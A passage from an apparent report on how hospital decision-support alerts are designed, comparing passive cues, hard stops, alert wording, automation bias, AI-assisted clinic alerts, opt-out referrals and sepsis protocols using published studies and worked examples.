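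A passive display can work when it appears where the clinician is already looking. The emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston changed its ordering screen to put a red highlight around the checkbox of any order already placed during the visit. There was no pop-up, and clinicians could still place a second order. In *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) compared the year before each change with the year after. Unintentional duplicates fell by 39% for laboratory tests (from 4,485 to 2,731) and 18% for radiology (from 956 to 782). Using a statistical model that adjusted for how busy the department was, among other things, they estimated immediate drops of 49% and 40%. Duplicate medication orders, which were already rare, did not fall.

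This was a before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the Vanderbilt trial. It also counted a duplicate only if someone later cancelled one of the two orders, so it missed any that nobody noticed. Still, the difference from Vanderbilt's icon makes sense. Clinicians already wanted to avoid ordering the same test twice by accident, and the highlight appeared beside the box they were about to tick. The icon sat in a general summary panel and called for an extra, awkward conversation. A quiet cue may be enough to prevent a slip but not to get a busy clinician to take on new work.

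### Blocking the order

In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a form of hard stop on orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The pair seemed ideal for the test because patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed, and Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

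The trial randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or to the usual practice, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene. Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within 10 minutes, to 57.2% of alerts in the blocking group and 13.5% in the control group. But after six months the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the blocking group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

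Accounts differ on how serious the delays were. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients came to harm, while HealthExec's *AIM Feature* described the delays as clinically important. In Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, Strom himself said that implementing the alert "actually hurt people". There were 194 alerts in the blocking group, so about one in 50 led to a known delay. Compared with usual practice, the block produced about 85 more desired responses, or roughly 21 for each delay. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many bleeds those 85 responses prevented, which the compliance rate doesn't measure. The rate would also have counted it as a success if a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed.

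After the trial, the two Penn hospitals used a system in which ordering both drugs triggered a call from a pharmacist. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Unlike a block, the call lets the pharmacist ask about the patient before anyone changes the order.

Designs other than a full block can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. In one of them, however, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

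Cleveland Clinic had more success blocking duplicate laboratory tests than warning doctors about them. According to Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (2014), the hospital first tried a pop-up, which doctors ignored. It then blocked second orders on the same day for a dozen tests that its medical staff had vetted. Blocked doctors saw the most recent result and could still order the test by phoning the laboratory and explaining why they wanted it, an option doctors had insisted on. The list later grew to more than 1,200 tests, and doctors used the phone option for only 3% of their orders.

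A block on duplicate laboratory orders prevented more than 90% of them at Cleveland Clinic's main campus. In the regional hospitals, where doctors could click past the alert, duplicates fell by slightly more than half. The hospitals and their doctors differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the block. Gary Procop, who helped lead the project, said half the regional practitioners were in private practice and that many might still write an order on paper and hand it to a clerk. A block would then have stopped a clerk or nurse from entering an order the doctor had already written. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* page still recommends alerts that doctors can bypass for its community hospitals, for similar reasons.

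IVTeam, which reproduces the published study's abstract, reports that the block stopped 11,790 orders in two years and saved $183,586, or about $16 a test. Horng and colleagues object that this figure leaves out the time doctors spent on the phone. That time was probably small. If about 3% of the orders that hit the block led to a call, doctors made around 365 calls in two years, or one every other day. A less visible harm would be a patient missing a needed test because the doctor did not think it worth a phone call. The investigators looked for adverse events and nobody reported any. This is reassuring, although it relies on someone connecting a missing blood test with what happened to the patient later.

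A little arithmetic shows why a block can be sensible for blood tests and risky for drugs. Let q be the share of blocked orders that were right for the patient, B the harm avoided by stopping a wrong order, and D the harm done by delaying a right one. Leaving aside the time staff spend getting round it, a block does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × B > q × D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of blocked orders were right and that stopping a wrong one avoids 1 unit of harm. Blocking then avoids an average of 0.97 units of harm per blocked order. If delaying a right order does 5 units of harm, the delays add an average of 0.15 units and the block is well worth having. If a delay does 50 units, they add 1.5 and the block does net harm, even though clinicians comply just as often. Blocking is therefore easiest to defend when almost no blocked order could be right, or when a mistaken block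 does little harm and someone can lift it quickly. The second condition usually holds for a blood test that already has a result from the same morning, but not for an anticoagulant for a patient who is forming clots.

Staff may also satisfy a hard stop without doing what it is meant to make them do. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises Powers and colleagues' review of 32 articles. Three of the four studies that compared hard stops with softer alerts favoured hard stops, and the fourth, on renewing orders for patient restraints, found no difference. None compared how often the two caused adverse events.

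Of the ten studies that reported on users' experience, three found poor acceptance. In one, some clinicians avoided a note template that required them to record the aim of chemotherapy. In another, the investigators suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered the block. Doctors who faced a compulsory pain assessment often completed it the fastest way they could, even if this left contradictory entries in the chart. These workarounds can also harm risk models, which draw their data from the same record.

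### Recommending an action or describing a risk

The FDA's distinction between informing a clinician and issuing a directive is partly a matter of wording, and wording can change behaviour even when refusal takes no more effort. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this online with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was white or African-American, and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

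One group decided without advice. The others saw output from a language model, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The researchers had also biased one version of the model by training it on only 2,000 short example sentences, so that it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

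The table gives the odds ratio for calling the police when the model's output favored doing so. A value of 1 would mean the model had no influence.

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Suppose a clinician would call the police in 20% of cases without a prompt (an invented figure). An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise this to 41%, and one of 0.87 would lower it to 18%, though the confidence interval for the 0.87 ratio includes no effect.

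Recommendations from the biased model also produced biased decisions. Among clinicians who saw them, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary did not mention. Clinicians who had no advice, or who saw the biased model's output as flags, showed no significant difference by race or religion. Clinical training gave little protection, since the recommendations biased clinicians and non-experts alike.

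However, clinicians also followed the unbiased model less when it only flagged a risk, with an odds ratio of 1.57 instead of 2.74. Softer wording weakens good advice along with bad, so a hospital that chooses it gives up some of the benefit of a sound model to limit the harm from a faulty one.

It is also unclear why clinicians ignored the biased flags. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have found that unreasonable. If so, they might not have noticed the bias in a model that suggested calling the police at an ordinary rate. The two formats also differed in more than wording. When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation groups saw advice to call for it, while the flag groups saw no flag.

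The experiment used written cases with no patient waiting. Hospital staff don't usually choose between police and medical help, although the choice resembles decisions about restraints or calling security. The summaries also stated race outright, which may have made participants more guarded. The experiment is good evidence that wording can matter a lot, but not that a sepsis alert would produce the same odds ratios.

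### Explanations and automation bias

Clinicians and regulators often ask for AI advice to come with an explanation, hoping that a clinician who can see the reasons behind the advice will notice when they are bad. Experiments with doctors have so far given this little support.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for 16 written sepsis cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested doses, or those suggested doses with a display of the variables that had mattered most to the system. Compared with no advice, seeing the AI's doses shifted the fluid rate by an average of 90 ml an hour, or 85 ml an hour when the explanation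 was added. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted it by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant.

Trainee doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors at 2.16, yet the suggestions still changed what they prescribed. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that evaluates an interface by asking staff whether they like it, or whether it influences them, may therefore learn little about its effect. The cases had no agreed correct dose, so the experiment measured influence and not error. The explanations were also very basic, and some doctors found them physiologically implausible.

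Explanations also made little difference in a task with right answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its prediction. Adding a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

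AI advice can improve clinicians' average accuracy while leading some of them into mistakes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone adopted a wrong answer from the AI. This rate is one measure of automation bias, and earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6 to 11%.

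Researchers also measure how far advice pulls a person's answer towards it. If I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final answer, the weight of the advice is

(F − I) / (A − I)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people generally move only about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimates of cancer risk. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement, so a weight of 0.5 does not prove bias, but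 it is a problem if clinicians give bad advice the same weight.

Half of the images came with a time limit. On these, the pathologists relied more on the AI, and when they followed wrong advice, their answers were further from the truth, though they didn't adopt wrong answers more often. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link with experience among intensive-care doctors. A hospital would therefore be unwise to count on its senior staff to catch a model's errors, especially on a busy shift.

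### Traffic lights at Penda Health

Hospitals and clinics can display some advice more forcefully than other advice. Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that varies the display with the seriousness of the problem. Penda built it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship.

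AI Consult runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and leaves it. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. The prompt defines the severity each colour represents and gives examples, so changing a threshold means rewriting the prompt instead of adjusting a number. Independent physicians later rated a sample of visits for treatment errors, and their ratings roughly corresponded to the colours.

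| Colour | What the clinician sees | What the clinician has to do | Visits with a treatment error when this was the final colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | Nothing | 34% |
| Yellow | A ringing bell | Nothing, but may open it | 54% |
| Red | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing | 68% |

Penda reached this design after several that worked less well. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice. Penda then tried running the model automatically when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it.

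An early automatic version showed only red alerts, which hid less serious problems. Because nothing appeared when all was well, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Showing a green tick when there were no problems fixed this. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of a half-finished note, causing a string of pointless pop-ups. Red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the prompt for these but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

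From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, in a study that covered almost 40,000 visits. For the other half, the model ran without showing its alerts. Penda then compared how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first, the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who had to acknowledge red pop-ups were hardly more likely to fix the problem than clinicians who never saw them.

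Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable. Colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians who rarely used the alerts, and managers sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and showed how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The changes overlapped, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from improvements to the tool and how much from coaching and ranking. But the red pop-up had been there from the start and had little effect on its own.

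The effect on errors grew over the same period. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could have been chance. In the main period they made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The reported figures imply treatment errors in about 50% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. The physicians who rated the visits did not know which clinicians had the tool, but they worked from the written record, so some of the gain may reflect better notes. Pairs of raters also agreed on whether a visit contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

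Korom and colleagues emphasise that clinicians keep the final decision, and on the screen they do, because they can pass a red alert with one acknowledgement. But departing from the advice counts against them in the ranking, a penalty the screen doesn't show. A clinician who rejects a red alert for a good reason gets the same mark as one who never read it. The physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits whose treatment stayed red.

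## Pre-selected orders, opt-outs and protocols

Penda's red pop-up flagged a problem and left the clinician to fix it. A hospital can also attach the fix to the alert. It can pre-select an order so that one click places it, or send a referral automatically unless a clinician cancels it. It can require a reason from anyone who declines, start a timer that the whole team sees, and authorise nurses to act without waiting for a physician. Clinicians can still refuse under these designs, but refusing takes more attention or explanation than it does when the screen only displays a score.

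### Ochsner's sepsis alert

Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, uses most of these methods together. Its *Revolutionizing Sepsis Management* (2024), written for an industry award, describes how the group built orders around Epic's sepsis model. A score of 10 to below 20 produces an orange "high risk" alert, and a score of 20 or more produces a red "very high risk" alert. Nurses and physicians get separate versions, which show the patient's recent vital signs and laboratory results.

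The red alert calls for a lactate test, which can reveal from a blood sample when tissues are short of oxygen. It reads "Per system protocol, lactate is required to be ordered." The order is already selected, so the clinician only has to click to accept it. To decline, the clinician must choose a button labelled "Cancelling order, disregard protocol."

Accepting and refusing take about the same number of clicks, so most of the pressure comes from the wording. A physician may have examined the patient and found a cause other than infection, but the wording of this button presents the decision as a breach of hospital rules. Elsewhere, Ochsner Health System describes a different reason for declining the red alert, which records that staff are not treating the patient for sepsis at this point. Ochsner was revising its alerts at the time, which may explain the two versions. Both buttons avoid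 the same blood test, but the first reads like an admission of fault instead of a clinical judgement. Ochsner closely monitors a report of how staff respond to alerts.

Declining also takes the patient off the hospital's list of possible sepsis cases and stops the red alert from firing again for 24 hours. Once one user answers an alert, other users don't see it during that time either. Ochsner did this to prevent duplicate orders. But the design gives clinicians who doubt that a patient has sepsis a reason to accept the test anyway, if they want colleagues to keep an eye on the patient.

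Despite its wording, the alert is not a hard stop, and in Ochsner's emergency departments it doesn't interrupt clinicians. On the wards, the alert appears in a highlighted part of the chart if the patient crossed the threshold before the clinician opened the chart, and pops up if the patient crosses it while the chart is open. A clinician who tries to close the chart without answering sees a message that the alert still needs a response. A red alert also sends a phone notification to the attending physician and a group of staff who usually specialise in deteriorating patients.

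If everyone ignores the alert and its pre-selected order, nobody draws blood. Pre-selection only makes one response easier for a clinician who has engaged with the alert, so it helps an overlooked patient less than a referral that proceeds automatically.

Accepting the order, on the other hand, starts a sepsis timer as well as a blood test. A hidden "phantom" order in each set of sepsis orders triggers the timer and lets analysts count how often staff follow the alert. The timer appears beside a checklist of antibiotics, fluids and other treatments that the whole care team can see. A needless lactate test does little harm, but a hospital that considers only that harm when judging this default will miss how the timer affects later decisions.

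Ochsner's figures suggest that staff did not treat "required" as absolute. Its 2024 goal was for inpatients to have a lactate order within three hours of the model's flag just 30% of the time, although that goal seems to cover orange flags as well as red ones. In 2023, Ochsner noticed that clinicians were placing lactate orders and then cancelling them before anyone collected the blood. It doesn't report how often this happened or why. Some of the orders may have been duplicates, but clinicians may also have found it easier to accept an order and cancel it later than to refuse it on the screen. One of the main measures on Ochsner's dashboard for very-high-risk patients is the share of alerts with a lactate order, and a cancelled order could still count towards it.

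Ochsner responded by adding another choice instead of making cancellation harder. Clinicians can now place a patient on "Sepsis WATCH", which tells nurses to check vital signs every hour for four hours and does not start the timer. For an orange alert, the software recommends this option if the patient meets fewer than two SIRS criteria and the orders if the patient meets two or more. A new alert appears after four hours, or sooner if the patient gets worse. An unsure clinician can therefore have the patient monitored without starting the protocol or taking the patient off the list.

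### Referrals that go ahead unless someone stops them

An opt-out referral makes action the default, because care starts even if the clinician never reads the message. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested opt-out referrals to palliative care at 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee. Palliative care treats symptoms and distress and can be given alongside cancer treatment, but oncologists often refer patients late or not at all.

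The trial used a simple rule-based score instead of a learned model. Software gave each patient points for risk factors taken from national palliative care guidelines. Every Sunday it selected patients with advanced lung cancer or certain digestive cancers who had enough points and an appointment that week. A staff member then checked the charts for mistakes.

In seven of the clinics, the patient's clinicians received an inbox message giving the reason the patient qualified. They could stop the referral by replying, and were asked to give a reason. If nobody opted out within 48 hours, a nurse coordinator phoned the patient, explained palliative care from a script and offered a visit. The other eight clinics continued their usual practice, and clinicians in both groups could still refer any patient themselves.

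In the opt-out clinics, 130 of 296 patients (43.9%) completed a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 22 of 266 (8.3%) in the other clinics. Clinicians opted out for only 31 patients. Their most common reason was that the patient's symptoms were not severe enough.

Parikh and colleagues regard the low opt-out rate as a promising sign that clinicians accepted the system. The rate is weak evidence of acceptance, because it counts clinicians who never opened the message the same as those who agreed. The patients' answers are more informative. Of the 265 patients whose clinicians did not opt out, 166 (62.6%) agreed to a visit and 99 did not, so patients turned down about three times as many referrals as clinicians did. A clinician's inattention could lead only to the offer of a visit, which the patient could decline.

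The trial also suggests that an opt-out can lead more patients to see a palliative care specialist when ranking clinicians does not. Physicians in both groups received reports comparing their referral rates with their peers', as they had for two years before the trial. With those reports alone, only about one eligible patient in twelve saw a specialist. Coaching and ranking seemed to help at Penda, but clinicians there also received alerts about the patient they were seeing.

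The opt-out default also narrowed the gap between patient groups. In the usual-care clinics, 5.5% of patients with lung cancer and 17.2% of those with digestive cancers completed a visit, compared with 43.3% and 46.2% in the opt-out clinics. Each specialty's habits matter less when a referral doesn't depend on an oncologist remembering to make it.

It is less certain whether the visits helped patients. Among the patients who died within 24 weeks, 6 of 92 (6.5%) in the opt-out clinics received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 (16.1%) in the other clinics. Under guidelines, such late treatment is a sign of poor care. The numbers are small, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Survival, late referral to hospice, quality of life and how heard patients felt did not differ significantly between the groups. Only about half of the patients who began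 the surveys completed one at 24 weeks, so the trial could have missed a benefit in how patients said they felt.

### An opt-out that covered only the reminder

An earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania used a more sophisticated model and a weaker default. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, wanted oncologists to talk more often with seriously ill patients about their prognosis and priorities. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email comparing how many of these conversations they and their peers had held, and a list of up to six patients with the highest risk, all at 10% or above. On the morning of each appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless the clinician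 had opted out.

The clinics started using the system in random order, so each could be compared with itself before the start. Among high-risk patients, conversations took place in 15.2% of encounters with the system and 3.6% without it.

| | Pennsylvania | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Learned estimate of the risk of death within 180 days | Points for risk factors in guidelines |
| If the clinician does nothing | A reminder arrives and no conversation happens | A nurse phones the patient and offers a visit |
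| Who does the extra work | The oncologist | A nurse coordinator and a palliative care specialist |
| Result among flagged patients | Conversations in 15.2% of encounters, up from 3.6% | Completed visits for 43.9% of patients, compared with 8.3% |

The two trials measured different things in different clinics, so the gap between 15% and 44% can't be attributed to the defaults alone. The relative increases were also fairly similar, to about four times and five times the original rate. Still, the Pennsylvania design left the difficult conversation to a busy oncologist. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* and suggested that future systems might involve palliative care referrals and staff other than clinicians, as the Tennessee trial did.

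After 40 weeks, conversations with high-risk patients had settled at 13.5% of encounters. Late cancer treatment fell here too, from 10.4% to 7.5% of patients who died. The size of this effect depends heavily on statistical adjustment, since the raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.7 and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.25. Deaths in hospital, intensive care near the end of life and hospice use did not change. Parikh and colleagues think defaults aimed at oncologists may work best on decisions that oncologists control, such as whether to order more chemotherapy, whereas hospice use also depends on local availability.

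The mortality model's contribution is unclear. Once the Pennsylvania system was running, 752 of the 1,262 recorded conversations (60%) were with patients whom the model had not classed as high-risk. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about mortality and began doing so with other patients. The counts in the emails also included conversations with all patients, so clinicians could improve their standing without following the list.

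A later trial of 4,450 patients tried to separate the effects of the package's components. According to *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024), clinicians in the control arm received messages naming their high-risk patients. Other arms added comparisons with peers, a short questionnaire that prepared patients for the conversation, or both. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports that adding both brought only a marginal improvement, so these additions may not help much once clinicians have a list of names. Because every arm received the list, the trial could not measure the effect of the list alone.

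### Defaults and unusual patients

A default can also go wrong when it is easy to refuse. Richardson (2020), in *How Should Clinicians’ Performance Be Assessed*, discusses a fictional case, written by the journal's editorial staff, in which a trainee doctor puts a woman with severe lung disease on a ventilator and accepts the settings that the ordering system fills in. The pressure is too high for her and probably injures her lungs, and she dies. The case is useful for thinking about responsibility but is not evidence that such deaths occur.

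The fictional doctor was under no pressure to accept the settings and could have changed them in seconds, but he did not know that they needed changing. In terms of the earlier rule, the burden of departing (k) was close to zero, but so was his estimate of the chance that the default was wrong (p). Removing penalties for refusal would not have helped him. Richardson argues that defaults act as implicit recommendations and influence trainees most, because trainees have less knowledge and confidence to question them.

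She also points out that the same settings may have saved other doctors from simple errors. Both can be true. Suppose, in an invented example, that a default is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and wrong for the other 50. Without the default, doctors choose badly for 8% of patients in each group. With it, they always keep the default for the 950, and notice that it needs changing for half of the 50.

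| | Wrong settings without a default | Wrong settings with a default |
|---|---|---|
| 950 typical patients | 76 | 0 |
| 50 unusual patients | 4 | 25 |
| All 1,000 patients | 80 | 25 |

The default prevents more than two-thirds of the errors, so a hospital that looks only at the total will rightly conclude that it works. But the default raises an unusual patient's risk of getting the wrong setting from 8% to 50%. Hart's patient, whose kidneys were failing, was unusual in this way. A hospital can keep most of the benefit by leaving the box blank for patients it can identify as unusual, so that the doctor has to choose.

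Richardson argues that the committee investigating the death should compare the doctor with peers who faced the same defaults. If most of them would have made the same mistake, the committee should not discipline him, and his supervisors and the hospital should share responsibility. She contrasts this with the argument that clinicians who keep every option also keep full responsibility for the outcome. She also wants hospitals to try such defaults in low-risk settings before using them in intensive care. Defaults can have a strong enough effect to justify this testing. She cites a US hospital where referrals to cardiac rehabilitation rose from at most 15% to as much as 90% after it made them opt-out.

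Generated text makes this problem harder. When a language model drafts a reply to a patient or queues an order for signature, the draft is the default, since it goes out as written unless the clinician changes it. A committee can review a pre-selected lactate order once because it is the same for everyone, but each drafted reply is different, so the clinician has to read it, and perhaps check it against the chart, to find any errors. Suppose one draft in 50 contains an error that would do 100 units of harm, and a proper check takes 3 units of effort. The expected harm from skipping the check is 2 units, so by the earlier rule the clinician signs without checking. With these invented numbers, a more accurate model would further weaken the reason to check, while a quicker check would strengthen it.

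### Nurse protocols and Medicare's sepsis measure

In a hospital, a nurse usually needs an order from a physician or other prescriber before drawing blood for a test. A standing protocol gives that permission in advance for patients who meet certain criteria. This removes the wait for an order and changes who has to justify which decisions.

Ochsner Health System's first sepsis alert sent staff to a screening form, which then recommended the appropriate orders. This took several steps, and Ochsner found that some nurses "did not feel empowered" to place the recommended lactate order. It put the orders into the alert itself and rewrote its written guideline so that nurses could place them. The change gave nurses authority they had lacked, but it also removed a reason to hold back, since a nurse with doubts must now weigh them against a guideline, an alert and a ready-made order that all support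 the same action.

At two Ochsner hospitals, a remote nurse goes through the list of flagged patients, orders a lactate test for those who screen positive, messages the bedside team and tracks the timer until staff finish the checklist. Ochsner reports that units with this service did almost seven times as many screenings as units without it, and performed four times better on its bundle of sepsis treatments. But the units are not very comparable, because the monitored group included an emergency department, while the other group included an intensive care unit and a transplant ward.

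The University of California San Diego sends alerts from its sepsis model, COMPOSER, to emergency nurses, who decide whether to involve a physician. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for about 55% of alerts. They could also answer that they did not suspect an infection or that treatment was already under way. The San Diego nurses can therefore dismiss an alert with a click if they think it is wrong, which the Kaiser policy that Elven Mitchell described does not allow.

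External quality measures give hospitals a reason to choose the stricter kind of protocol. Under Medicare's SEP-1 measure, a hospital gets credit for a patient with sepsis only if staff complete every applicable part of a bundle of care. Within three hours, staff should measure lactate, take blood cultures, and give broad-spectrum antibiotics and, for some patients, fluids. Within six hours, patients who need them should also receive drugs to raise blood pressure, a reassessment and a second lactate test.

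Under this all-or-nothing scoring, small lapses can greatly lower a hospital's score. If seven steps apply and staff complete each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, only 56% of patients receive the full bundle. Reaching 60% requires completing each step about 93% of the time. A hospital scored this way has good reason to pre-select orders, start timers and discourage exceptions, because one omission can lose the credit for every other step unless the measure's rules excuse it.

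Payment adds to the pressure. Ochsner Health System wrote in 2024 that Medicare had just added SEP-1 to its value-based payment, so performance on it would affect what hospitals are paid, and that each Ochsner campus needed to reach 60% that year. The group's rate had risen from 41% in the first quarter of 2021 to 65% in the last quarter of 2023. Ochsner also introduced an incentive for using its sepsis order panel in emergency departments, with a target of 68%. It warned that incentives should never detract from clinical judgement and that nobody should expect full compliance. The caution is sensible, but neither the red alert's refusal button nor the bundle score distinguishes a considered exception from an oversight.

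A rule like this is most likely to clash with a clinician's judgement over fluids. The standard in San Diego was 30 ml per kilogram of body weight within three hours for patients with septic shock or low blood pressure. For someone who weighs 70 kg, this is 2.1 litres, the kind of volume that worried Hart. Before COMPOSER, staff there met this standard for 54% of patients, while 83% received antibiotics on time. The rate for fluids rose to 59% afterwards. The study doesn't show how many of the remaining 41% received less because of an oversight and how many because staff decided to give less.

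### Whether patients did better

The best argument for strong defaults and protocols is that more patients may survive. Ochsner reports that deaths among patients admitted mainly for sepsis fell from 842 in 2022 to 730 in 2023. Its mortality index, which divides actual deaths by the number expected for patients that ill, fell from 1.04 to 0.87 and improved at 23 of 28 sites. Ochsner describes the 112 fewer deaths as additional lives saved. Using the index gives a higher estimate, about 143, because the expected number of deaths rose.

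This is a large improvement, but Ochsner's figures can't show what caused it. There was no comparison group, and the hospitals were also training staff, setting up local sepsis committees and trying out remote nurses. The measures that the alerts should have affected most directly, including lactate orders and prompt antibiotics, improved by only about 3%, while the mortality index fell by 16%. The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. Ochsner reports a 28% fall in the index from the first quarter of 2022, but it is about 21% from the first quarter of 2021.

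The alerts may also have changed which patients the index counts. Ochsner Health System notes that the alerts lead staff to diagnose and document sepsis more often. If the index overestimates how ill the additional patients are, it can fall without the alerts saving any lives. The "required" wording was among the changes Ochsner was still making in 2024, so it may have had little to do with the 2023 results.

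A randomised study of Epic's sepsis model provides stronger evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results for 598 emergency patients with sepsis at a single centre. The details match the MetroHealth trial, in which patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner. Over 28 days, those patients also spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Randomisation makes it likely that the intervention caused the difference, but the intervention combined the flag with an automatic notification to a pharmacist.

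Boussina and colleagues compared 705 days before COMPOSER was introduced with 145 days after. Among the study's 6,217 patients with sepsis, in-hospital mortality was 10.3% before the introduction and 9.5% afterwards, a difference of 0.8 percentage points, or about nine lives. The headline result is a larger reduction of 1.9 points, or 22 lives, because it is measured against the 11.4% mortality that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on this prediction. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals but not at the other.

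San Diego's results are still plausible, partly because the alert added little to each nurse's work. Each nurse saw an average of 1.65 alerts a month and left only about 6% unanswered. COMPOSER marks a patient as indeterminate when the data differ too much from the cases it was trained on. Earlier work found that this cut false alarms by 75%, and it resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to withhold advice when a prediction is uncertain. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a physician. This could be because the notification sped up treatment, or because nurses notified physicians about the patients who most obviously had sepsis.

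Another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), monitored more than 590,000 patients at five hospitals and asked a clinician to confirm each sepsis alert. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower among patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. All of these patients had an alert, so the comparison doesn't show what TREWS adds to ordinary care. Slow confirmation may also reflect an overstretched team, whose patients could do worse with or without an alert. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but described the result as an association.

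This result also does not show whether TREWS was better than the alerts it replaced. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff at one community hospital had previously used a rule-based pop-up that combined the SIRS criteria with signs of organ failure.

| Programme | What accompanied the score | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochsner | Pre-selected orders, timers, nurse protocols, training, some remote nurses | 2023 with 2022 | Mortality index of 0.87, down from 1.04 |
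| Epic model, randomised study | Notification to a pharmacist | Standard care | 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 |
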